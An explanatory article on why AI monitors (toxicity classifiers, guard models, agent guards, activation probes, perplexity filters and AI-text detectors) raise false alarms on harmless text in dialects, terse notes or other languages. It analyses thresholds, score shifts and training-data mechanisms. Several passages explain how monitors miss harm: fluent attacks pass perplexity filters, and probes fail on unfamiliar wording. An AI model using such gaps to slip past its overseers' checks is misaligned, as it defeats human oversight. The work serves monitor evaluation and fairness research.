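# Writing Style and False Positives in AI Monitors

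## Monitors, false positives and stylistic distance

A monitor is an automated system that scores what people send to an AI model or online platform, what the model writes or does, or the model's internal state, so that software or staff can block or review whatever is harmful. Companies use monitors on comment sections, chatbots and AI agents (models that act through software tools). Monitors miss some harmful inputs and flag some harmless ones. A flag on a harmless input is called a false positive.

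Most monitors learn from examples. A monitor's training distribution is the range of inputs in those examples and how often each kind appears, and it never covers all ways of writing evenly. Edited American English is common, while Indian English, hurried notes and Amharic are rare. People who write in the rarer ways and mean no harm may therefore set off more false alarms than everyone else.

### What monitors read

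The best-known toxicity classifier for comments is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Publishers use the score to warn commenters, sort comments for moderators or let readers filter them out. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the tool scores a text without the conversation around it, that the score does not correspond to severity or any other real-world quantity, and that each user picks the cut-off. The service runs until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

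AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a finished text. Many rely on how predictable the wording is. When a detector flags a text, it usually alerts a teacher or an editor instead of blocking the text, and that person may then accuse the writer.

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe. HaloGuard 1.0, for example, reads a user's request before the main model receives it and returns a verdict with a policy category. The application can then block the request, pass it to a larger model, ask for clarification, log it or send it to a human (*HaloGuard 1.0* technical report, 2026).

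An agent guard checks an AI agent's actions, unlike an ordinary guard model, which checks messages. Before the agent makes a tool call, such as sending an email or moving money, the guard reads the user's request, the task history and the proposed call, and blocks the call if it appears unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 such guards in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*.

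A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes those numbers anyway. They are also fragile. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. An alarm from a probe can stop an agent, escalate a request or trigger a human review.

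### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nearly all of these monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 messages, 50 are harmful and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the monitor flags, here 38 of 950, or 4 percent. Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 40 of 78, or about 51 percent, and it depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. The monitor's operating point is its combination of a 4 percent false positive rate and 80 percent recall. A higher threshold gives a different operating point, with fewer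 false positives and more missed harmful messages.

Now suppose that 50 of the 950 harmless messages come from people whose style was rare in the monitor's training data. The monitor flags 20 of those 50 and 18 of the other 900. The overall false positive rate is still 4 percent, but it is 40 percent for the first group and 2 percent for everyone else.

This can happen even if the monitor has good discrimination, which is the ability to score harmful messages above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose that in the rare style, harmless messages score between 0.3 and 0.7 and harmful ones score above 0.8. The AUC within that style is 1, so the 20 false alarms come entirely from the threshold. A threshold of 0.75 for that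 style would remove them and still catch every harmful message. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, call this pattern a score shift. One threshold may still work for all text if the shift is small, but if it is large, the threshold that is best for most text produces false positives in the rare style.

Real monitors can rank cases well and still perform poorly at a chosen alarm threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained probes on an agent facing planted malicious instructions. One probe had an AUC of 0.922, yet at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5 percent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. On two other monitors in the same test, thresholds meant to give 10 percent false alarms gave 18.7 and 20.0 percent. Because the test had fewer than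 the 40 positive cases Gao had set in advance as a minimum, these results are more a warning than a measurement.

The same threshold can also flag more harmless text in one language than in another. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran an open toxicity classifier on harmless texts that share surface features with harmful ones, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, with a threshold of 0.5 for both. A better threshold would not have helped much here, because the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in all eleven languages tested.

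### Style, topic and language

A message's style is how it is written, and its topic is what it is about. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) also distinguishes topic from content. Two messages have the same content if one paraphrases the other, whereas two posts about hobbies share a topic but may have nothing else in common.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard English | My father has forgotten the password to his email. How can he get back into the account? |
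| Dialect (Indian English) | My father, he has forgotten password to his email. How he can get back into account? |
| Terse note | dad forgot email password, how get back in |
| Translation (German) | Mein Vater hat das Passwort für seine E-Mail vergessen. Wie kommt er wieder in das Konto? |

The dialect version is invented, but its features (a doubled subject, missing articles, a question without inversion) are among the 22 that Demszky, Sharma and colleagues list in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020). The paper stresses that a dialect is a bundle of correlated features that its speakers use to different degrees, so no single sentence represents Indian English. The last three forms are content-fixed rewrites of the first, which change the wording or the language but keep the meaning and the correct label. If a monitor passes the standard version and flags the dialect version,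 the difference in form caused the different result.

The question "How do I make a bath bomb?" is in ordinary standard English, so a monitor that flags it has made a topic error by reacting to the word "bomb". Rephrasing the question in dialect would keep that word, while asking about bath salts instead would remove it without changing the style.

Topic errors are common enough to obscure the effect of style in a study that doesn't control for topic. *Exstill* (2026) reports a comparison, run by the developer of a competing guard, in which the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models each flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *SelfGuard* (2026) comes closer to separating the causes. It uses 218 harmless inputs each for risky wording, odd formatting, and mismatches between image and text. Risky wording had the highest false positive rate,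 at 18.35 percent.

The distinction also matters to developers, because the two kinds of error may need different training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* separates boundary false positives, on requests close to a forbidden topic, from baseline false positives, on everyday requests, and its training data include separate harmless examples to reduce each. A flag on the forgotten-password request would be a baseline error, because the request is not close to any forbidden topic, so training on thousands of harmless questions about explosives may do little to prevent it.

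In natural text, topic and style vary together. People may write more formally about their careers than about their hobbies, as Wegmann and colleagues note, and communities differ in what they discuss as well as in how they write. A high false alarm rate on one community's posts therefore doesn't by itself show that style is the cause.

Language should also be treated separately from style, because translation replaces nearly every word and sometimes the script, but every language has both formal and casual writing. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested the two separately. They translated only the user's instruction into five languages, reworded it in English in six ways (including terse, casual and typo-filled versions), and added a placebo that changed only spaces. English rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points more than the placebo did, and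 every guard whose verdicts changed at all changed more under translation. Verdicts can change in either direction, so these figures are not false positive rates. They do suggest that results on translated text are a poor guide to the effects of dialect or terseness, and vice versa.

### Measuring stylistic distance

Stylistic distance is how much a text's form, apart from its content, differs from what is common in a monitor's training data. Outside researchers rarely see a commercial monitor's training data, so they use proxies for it.

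Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T words, it is exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p), where p is the probability the model gave each word given the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. A model tuned on a monitor's training data would give low perplexity to familiar wording, but also high perplexity to an unfamiliar topic. Repetition alone can lower perplexity.

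Embeddings turn a text into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists serves as a measure of distance between the texts. Ordinary embeddings mostly capture meaning, while style embeddings are supposed to place similarly written texts close together regardless of topic. Wegmann and colleagues trained theirs to pick out two Reddit posts by the same author, using a decoy from the same conversation so that topic would be of little help. *StyleDistance* (2024) argues that embeddings trained this way still capture some content, and instead uses machine-written examples that state the same thing in different styles.

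Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It needs a reference version, so it works for rewrites but not for a standalone message. Dialect feature density counts grammatical markers of dialect. Much of this work draws on the eWAVE atlas, which documents 235 features across 77 varieties of English, according to *Trans-EnV* (2025). Demszky and colleagues trained recognisers for ten features of Indian English to an average AUC of 0.848, using about five hand-made example pairs per feature. *DiaLLM* (2026) uses a density score over 135 eWAVE features to track how far training moves a model towards dialect. For whole languages, researchers often use the amount of available data instead. Demirkiran and Ernstberger use a published scale that puts German and French in class 5, Turkish in class 4, and Swahili and Amharic in class 2.

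These measures can give very different results, as with the password request. By edit distance, the German version is much further from the standard version than the dialect version is, since it shares no words with the standard version and the dialect version is only five word edits away. By feature density, the dialect version scores high, with four markers in 16 words, and the German version scores zero. By data class, German is about as close as a foreign language gets, and the dialect has no class of its own because it is English.

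A large distance also does not mean that a classifier will fail. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, separate semantic features, which affect the correct label, from background features such as genre and formality, which do not. They trained a sentiment classifier on short film reviews and tested it on reviews of businesses. Perplexity distinguished the two sets almost perfectly (AUC 0.987), while the classifier's own confidence barely distinguished them (0.575). The classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews (94.4 percent) than on the film reviews (93.8 percent). On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, perplexity distinguished the new texts about equally well (0.967), but accuracy fell from 90.1 to 77.9 percent.

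Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, compared 12 distance measures over 130 pairings of training and test data. No measure was best on all three tasks. Cosine distance, a popular measure based on angles, had correlations of 0.018, 0.223 and −0.012 with the loss of performance on the three tasks, while some measures based on word frequencies reached about 0.7 on sentiment analysis. These results concern distances between datasets and overall performance, so they can only suggest how distance affects false alarms on a single message. Still, the measures differ enough that any study reporting an effect of "distance" should name the one it used.

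### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis being tested is that false positives rise with stylistic distance. Among harmless messages with the same meaning, the monitor should flag a larger share of those whose form is further from the training distribution.

A rival view holds that direction matters more than distance. An unusual style that happens to resemble the harmful training examples raises the score; one that resembles the harmless examples, or nothing in particular, may lower it. The agent guards already give some support for this. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated requests into German, the false positive rate of one guard, Nemotron 3.5 30B, rose by 4.7 points, and that of another, ShieldAgent, fell by 7.6. The translations were identical. Distance alone, on any measure that ignores the monitor, cannot account for opposite signs. (ShieldAgent judges a whole course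 of action while the labels belong to single steps, so its exact figure deserves some caution.)

The labels may instead be at fault. If annotators mistook harmless dialect for abuse, a monitor that learned their labels perfectly would keep flagging that dialect, and training it on more examples labeled the same way would not help. Sabadin and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect.

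Scarce data is the remaining possible explanation, and it overlaps with distance because rare styles are usually distant ones. Unlike distance, though, scarcity should make a monitor worse at telling harmful from harmless text in that style, so misses should rise along with false alarms and the AUC should fall. Sabadin and colleagues doubt that scarcity is the full explanation, because the best-documented dialect penalty affects African American English, a variety of the best-resourced language. Their argument is weaker than it looks, since correctly labelled, harmless examples of African American English can be scarce even when English data is abundant.

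More than one of these explanations may apply to the same monitor, and the false positive rate alone is not enough to tell them apart. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, a keyword list flagged none of the harmless Hindi messages, the best result in any language. The list was in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, but the messages were in Latin letters, so the list matched nothing and also missed all of the implicit hate.

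## Why an unusual style can change a monitor's score

### Normally distributed scores

Suppose that a monitor's scores for harmless messages from a group g follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation, or spread, s. If the monitor flags every score above a threshold t, the group's false positive rate is

1 − Φ((t − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

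Let the harmless messages of a standard group have mean 0 and spread 1. A 1 percent false positive rate then requires a threshold of 2.33. If another group's mean is half a standard deviation higher, its messages need to land only 1.83 above their own average to set off an alarm, and about 3.4 percent of them do. If that group's spread is also 25 percent larger, the rate is about 7.2 percent. If its mean is half a standard deviation lower and its spread is normal, the rate is about 0.24 percent. The same calculation works for stricter and looser thresholds:

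| Harmless scores in the group | Threshold for 0.1% | Threshold for 1% | Threshold for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (mean 0, spread 1) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Mean 0.5 higher | 0.48% | 3.4% | 21.7% |
| Mean 0.5 higher, spread 1.25 | 1.9% | 7.2% | 26.6% |
| Mean 0.5 lower | 0.02% | 0.24% | 3.7% |
| Mean 0.5 lower, spread 1.25 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 7.7% |

The same shift in the mean raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. The rate about doubles at the loosest threshold and nearly quintuples at the strictest. In the last row, the group gets more false alarms than the standard group at 0.1 percent but fewer at 10 percent, so two studies of the same monitor could reach opposite conclusions about the same writers if they used different thresholds.

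Real scores are rarely exactly normal, but their mean and spread can still explain much of a change in the false positive rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examined how model updates changed probes' false positive rates. Mean and spread together accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90 percent of 63 cases, compared with 73 percent for the mean alone.

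The formula has no term for distance from the training data, so an unusual style can raise the mean, lower it or leave it unchanged. The same formula applies to individual words, and Borkan and colleagues found that these shifted scores in both directions in the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, which they tested on simple template sentences. Harmless sentences with "homosexual" scored above nearly all other harmless sentences, while those with "straight" scored below a randomly chosen harmless sentence about three times in four.

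The evidence on language is similar. In a test reported in *SITO* (2026), a commercial text-safety service flagged 1.3 percent of harmless English texts, 0.8 percent of Ukrainian translations and 4.3 percent of harmless texts originally written in Ukrainian. The uncertainty ranges for English and original Ukrainian overlap. All the false positives in original Ukrainian were on texts that differ from a harmful text by a minimal edit, so the difficulty of those cases probably explains the gap better than the language does.

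### Shifted scores and confused rankings

Different faults can produce a false positive rate of 3.4 percent, and moving the threshold can fix only some of them. We can show this by adding harmful messages with a mean score of 3 and a spread of 1 to the model and keeping the threshold at 2.33.

| Change in the unusual style | False positive rate | Recall | AUC within the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
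| All scores 0.5 higher | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Only harmless scores 0.5 higher | 3.4% | 75% | 0.96 |
| Harmless 0.5 higher, harmful 0.5 lower | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |

When all scores rise by the same amount, the score shift is a calibration problem, and a threshold of 2.83 for that style would restore both original rates. In the last two cases, discrimination is also worse. A higher threshold would still remove the extra false alarms, but the monitor would miss more harm than it does in the standard style.

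### Covariate shift and equal content

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs a model receives, while the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally. Training inputs x come from one distribution, P_train(x), and later inputs come from another, but the labels y follow the same rule, P(y | x), in both. Harmless messages in a rare dialect fit this definition. They may be far more common among a product's users than in the training data, but they are harmless in both.

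Covariate shift would not hurt a monitor that had learned the rule perfectly. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives a short derivation for the case where style has nothing to do with the label. If the semantic and background features of a text are independent of each other, then

P(y | x) ∝ P(semantic features | y) × P × P(y)

The background features are equally common under every label, so the middle term is the same for "harmful" and "harmless" and cancels out. Two messages with the same content then get the same score, even if their styles differ.

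In practice, either condition can fail. Style may be related to the labels in the training data, so that the middle term doesn't cancel. Or the monitor may have learned only a rough version of the rule, which is accurate where examples were plentiful and unreliable elsewhere. A monitor computes its score from the words of a message, and it learns to score two wordings of the same request alike only if its training examples show that the difference is irrelevant. Training also does little to correct errors on rare styles, because they barely affect overall accuracy. If a style makes up 0.1 percent of the training examples, getting every one of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

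How much accuracy a classifier loses on a new kind of text depends on which kind it was trained on, as well as on how different the two kinds are. In the same paper, a classifier trained on short film reviews lost no accuracy on business reviews, but one trained on business reviews fell from 98.2 percent accuracy to 88.9 percent on film reviews. Perplexity distinguished the two kinds of text equally well in both directions. The drop occurred partly because the film reviews were harder to classify.

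### Learned shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Suppose a dialect marker, such as a dropped article, appears in 6 percent of a monitor's harmful training examples and 2 percent of its harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, if the marker is otherwise unrelated to the content, seeing it triples the odds of harm. A message that would have scored 0.20 without the marker scores 0.43 with it. If the marker were instead three times as common in the harmless examples, the same message would score 0.08, and the monitor would be more likely to miss harmful messages in the dialect.

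Imbalances this large occur in real data. In the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 8 percent were toxic overall, but 28 percent of those that referred to homosexuality were. The odds of toxicity for these comments were therefore about 4.6 times the overall odds. A classifier that treats such references as evidence of toxicity can be more accurate on the whole dataset and still be unfair to everyone who mentions gay people without malice.

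Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed that probes can rely heavily on sentence patterns as a shortcut. They trained probes that separated malicious instructions from ordinary ones with over 98 percent accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets to remove the sentence patterns, the probes flagged at most 17 percent.

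This result supports the view that the direction in which a prompt's style differs from the training data matters more than how far it differs. The harmless prompts that set off the alarms were close in form to the harmful half of the training data, and the alarms mostly stopped once the wording became less like it. The same probes also missed harm in unfamiliar forms. One trained on a set of forbidden questions caught none of the harmful prompts in another test set, HarmBench.

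A simple shortcut raises the scores of harmless and harmful messages by roughly the same amount, so false positives and recall rise together, and it mostly harms calibration. The first Perspective model came close to this pattern. Toxic sentences containing "homosexual" outscored harmless ones containing the same word 98 percent of the time. But those harmless sentences also outscored toxic sentences about other groups 57 percent of the time, so no single threshold could work for both sets. For the probes, Wang and colleagues report accuracy at one threshold, which doesn't show whether harmful messages still ranked above harmless ones.

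### Misread labels and missing examples

When annotators misread messages, their labels can damage a monitor's calibration or discrimination. Suppose they mark 20 percent of the harmless messages in some dialect as harmful, with no pattern to which ones. The scores that best predict their labels are then at least 0.2 for every message in the dialect, so a threshold of 0.15 would flag them all. Harmful messages would still score higher than harmless ones, so this is a calibration problem. It becomes a discrimination problem if the annotators consistently misread particular phrases, such as a friendly insult, because the monitor will rank those phrases alongside real abuse.

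Mistakes of this kind are hard to detect from inside a project. If the annotators who labeled the training data also label the test set, the monitor's false positives count as correct detections, and its performance on the dialect may look excellent. New labels from people who know the dialect would expose the problem. If the gap in false positives remained after the monitor was trained on those labels, the original annotators were probably not its main cause.

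Correct labels don't help much if the training data contain few harmless examples in a style. Sabadin and colleagues cite published tests in which four hate-speech classifiers correctly judged only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but nearly all harmless profanity. They attribute the difference to the training data, which contain many harmless examples of profanity because people often swear for emphasis, but few friendly uses of slurs.

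Changes to Perspective provide a more direct test. Jigsaw had added non-toxic training comments containing certain identity words, mostly short ones, where the imbalance was worst. Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of the model with the sixth on template sentences. The chance that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored below a toxic sentence about other groups rose from 43 to 91 percent, and for "gay" from 57 to 84 percent. Results on real short comments also improved for most groups, but not for those for which Jigsaw had added no non-toxic examples, such as Black and Asian people. Results on longer comments changed much less. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but these differences across groups and lengths are what we would expect if a shortage of harmless examples had caused the errors.

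The effect on misses depends on which training examples are scarce. If only harmless examples in a style are scarce, the monitor may learn to associate the style with harm, which resembles a shortcut. Misses should rise and the AUC should fall only if harmful examples in that style are scarce too.

### Far from the training data

The best-known theoretical result on how neural networks handle inputs unlike their training data concerns ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a classifier assigns some class a probability close to 1 if an input moves far enough in nearly any direction.

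A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each, so an input that keeps moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the difference between the class scores grows in proportion to the distance, and the usual conversion of scores to probabilities pushes the confidence towards 1. Suppose that the log-odds of harm along one line are 0.2 × distance − 1. At distance 10 the probability of harm is 73 percent, and at distance 50 it is 99.99 percent. Along another line the slope could be −0.2, and the network's confidence that the input is harmless would approach 1 instead. The theorem doesn't determine which class wins, so it predicts false positives in some unusual styles and misses in others.

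It is also a weak explanation for false alarms on real text. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Text has similar limits, because even a message in a rare dialect consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most language models also use layer normalisation or a close variant, which rescales the numbers inside the network for each input. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved for idealised, infinitely wide networks that a single such step keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. In their experiments, small networks without the step continued the last trend in the data indefinitely, while networks with it soon levelled off. A bounded score can still exceed a monitor's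 threshold, though, so this result doesn't rule out ordinary false alarms.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that neural networks often become less certain on strange inputs. Across eight datasets, predictions drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. That constant was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the mix of labels in the training set. They suggest this happens because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed internal constants dominate the output. Only one of the eight datasets was text (Amazon reviews), and the pattern failed for some inputs, including ones designed to fool the network.

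If the drift also occurs in monitors, the training mix and the threshold together determine whether it causes missed harm or false positives. If 30 percent of a monitor's training examples were harmful, its scores for harmless and harmful messages in a very strange style would both approach 0.3 and would barely distinguish the two. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would flag almost nothing in that style and miss most harmful messages. With a threshold of 0.2, it would flag nearly everything, including harmless messages.

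Guard models are usually built on pretrained language models, and their default on unfamiliar inputs may be different. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers to questions were correct. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, one version was trained only on correct answers and the other only on wrong ones. Both were trained on an even mix of correct and wrong answers to familiar questions. On new questions beyond the model's knowledge, the first version drifted towards "correct" and the second towards "wrong".

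The experiment varied knowledge, not style, so applying its result to monitors is a conjecture, though a testable one. If the only Swahili in a guard model's training data is translated attacks, the model should give harmless Swahili high scores, even if most of the training data is harmless. Adding harmless Swahili to the training data should lower those scores.

### Perplexity filters

Some monitors flag unfamiliar text on purpose. Perplexity filters became a defence against automated attacks that add gibberish to a harmful request to make a model comply. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a filter that blocks any prompt with a perplexity above the highest value found in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. It caught all the gibberish attacks in the basic test but also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. Because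 of how the threshold was set, it let all those plainly worded harmful requests through.

A filter like this measures how surprising the wording is, which has no fixed relation to meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a small example with the language model GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
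| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

A typo that leaves the meaning intact multiplies the perplexity by almost eight, while reversing the meaning less than doubles it. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 500 would block only the version with the typo.

Many harmless inputs have high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics could cause many false positives, and that one threshold may not suit all topics. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, add multilingual, noisy and long prompts. From two public collections of questions and instructions, they picked 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of fluent attacks. Perplexity separated these prompts from the attacks about as well as chance, with an AUC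 within 0.04 of 0.5 on all six models tested. The matching made this result likely, but they could match the prompts only because ordinary collections contain plenty of harmless prompts in the same perplexity range as the attacks.

Perplexity also depends on the language model that computes it. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes an AI-text detector that uses perplexity. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2, which is older and more English-centred, raised the detector's false positive rate by 6.1 percentage points and made detection worse, especially on multilingual text. A style that is unusual for one filter can therefore be ordinary for another.

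If perplexity is the measure of distance, the hypothesis that false positives rise with distance is true almost by definition for filters that block high-perplexity text. The harmful text these filters miss should be mostly fluent and ordinary-sounding. A separate threshold for each language could even out the false alarms across languages, but it would not give the filter any information about harm. For AI-text detectors that flag predictable wording, false positives fall with distance instead. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) predicts that second-language writers will follow standard English syntax more closely, which may be why they set off more of these detectors' alarms.

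### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | Errors that should rise in the style | What suffers | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style marker goes with harmful labels | False positives; misses should fall | Mostly calibration | Removing the marker leaves the score unchanged |
| Annotators misread the style | False positives, hidden if the same annotators label the test | Calibration if mistakes are random, discrimination if they follow certain phrases | The gap survives training on labels from people who know the style |
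| Few harmless examples in the style | False positives; also misses if harmful examples are scarce | Calibration if only harmless examples are scarce, otherwise discrimination too | Adding correctly labelled harmless examples doesn't reduce the gap |
| Extreme confidence far from the data | False positives or misses, depending on the direction | Either or both | Scores in the style are no more extreme than elsewhere |
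| Drift towards a default score | False positives if the default is above the threshold, misses if it is below | Discrimination | Scores in the style vary as much as elsewhere |
| Filter flags high perplexity | False positives on odd wording, misses on fluent harm | Discrimination | Among harmless rewrites, alarms don't rise with perplexity |

Comparing several styles or languages can help explain why their scores differ. If the main difference is that some score higher than others relative to a shared threshold, those with the most false positives should have the fewest misses. Sabadin and colleagues call this negative relationship coupling, and treat strong coupling as a sign that calibration or coverage determines how errors are distributed across languages. A lack of coupling proves little, because a monitor can be equally bad at recognising harm in every language.

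Several mechanisms can also act on the same message. A hurried note full of typos might have high perplexity, resemble the misspelled attacks in a guard model's training data and have few harmless counterparts there. Correcting the spelling would change all three, so a drop in the score would show that the misspellings affected it, but not through which mechanism. Adding harmless misspelled notes to the training data, with everything else fixed, would better test whether a lack of harmless examples had raised the score.

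## Comparing groups of writers: detectors of AI-written text

Researchers who test AI-text detectors can be almost sure that a person wrote any text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a detector that flags such a text is almost certainly wrong. The simplest test is therefore to collect texts from before that date by two groups of writers and compare what share of each group's texts a detector flags.

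### How the detectors work

Language models tend to produce likely words, so their text is usually easier for another language model to predict than human text is. Perplexity-based detectors compute a text's perplexity, or a related measure such as how high each word ranks among the model's predictions, and flag text that is too predictable. The perplexity filters in the previous section instead flag text that is too unpredictable.

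Predictable wording is weaker evidence than it seems. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, points out that the best test of a text x would be a likelihood ratio:

p(x | AI) / p(x | human)

Perplexity reflects how likely a language model is to write a text, but not how likely a human is to write it. A language model may well write "I am writing to apply for the position of", but so may a human applicant, so the phrase is hardly evidence either way. A perplexity-based detector still treats it as evidence of machine writing. Methods such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars reduce this problem by comparing the text's probability with a baseline, such as other words a model might have chosen in the same places or a second model's predictions.

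Developers build trained detectors by fine-tuning a language model on labelled examples of human and machine text. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) classifies the commercial GPTZero and the open Desklib as detectors of this type. A trained detector can use any feature that separates its examples, but predictability often still matters. When Smirnov raised the setting that makes a language model pick less likely words, a trained detector labelled as human 86 of 100 samples that it had previously caught.

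### The 2023 study of second-language essays

The best-known comparison of writers is by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023 they ran seven widely used detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 88 essays written by American eighth-graders and 91 human-written practice essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum.

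The detectors flagged an average of 61.22 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5.19 percent of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 (97.8 percent). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) wrongly attributes the 97.8 percent figure to a single detector.

Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary.

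| Essays | Average share flagged |
|---|---|
| TOEFL, original | 61.22% |
| TOEFL, with word choices "enhanced" to sound native | 11.77% |
| American, original | 5.19% |
| American, with word choices simplified to sound non-native | 56.65% |

After the enhancement, only one TOEFL essay was flagged by all seven detectors. The TOEFL half of this experiment is more convincing than the American half. ChatGPT had edited the simplified American essays, so some of the extra flags may have been correct detections of its work. It had also edited the enhanced TOEFL essays, yet their flag rate fell by 49 percentage points. ChatGPT's involvement can't explain that drop, but the enhanced essays also had higher perplexity, meaning their text was less predictable, which can.

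Within the TOEFL set, the 18 essays that every detector flagged were also more predictable, with significantly lower perplexity than the other 73. All 91 came from the same forum, so this comparison avoids most of the differences between Chinese test-takers and American schoolchildren.

The flagged essays used common words and familiar phrasing, which made them unusually predictable to the language model behind the perplexity score and therefore similar to machine text. The result does not show a general penalty for unusual writing. If the same writers had instead used rare words and surprising phrasing, these detectors would probably have passed their essays, even if the essays were just as far from typical human prose.

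### Weaknesses of the study

The samples were small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 61 against 5 percent. A bigger problem is that the two groups differed in age, country, task and schooling as well as first language. People preparing for a standardized test may also rehearse stock phrases. Length may matter too. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and was not part of the study, says that all 91 TOEFL essays had fewer than 150 words.

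The detectors are also old. Liang and colleagues note that most of them relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and that other methods might behave differently. The 61 percent figure fairly describes seven products in March 2023, but it is a poor estimate for any detector on sale now.

### Polished writing can look more like a machine

Later work supports the explanation based on predictability better than it supports the idea that second-language writers are always the ones at risk. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each in its original form and after a professional editor had revised it. Content and author stay the same within each pair. If detectors simply penalised second-language English, editing should have reduced the false positives on all of them. The following rates are for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022:

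| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (compares with a baseline) | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ (uses patterns in word probabilities) | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars (compares two models) | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE (trained) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR (trained) | 88.3% | 86.4% |

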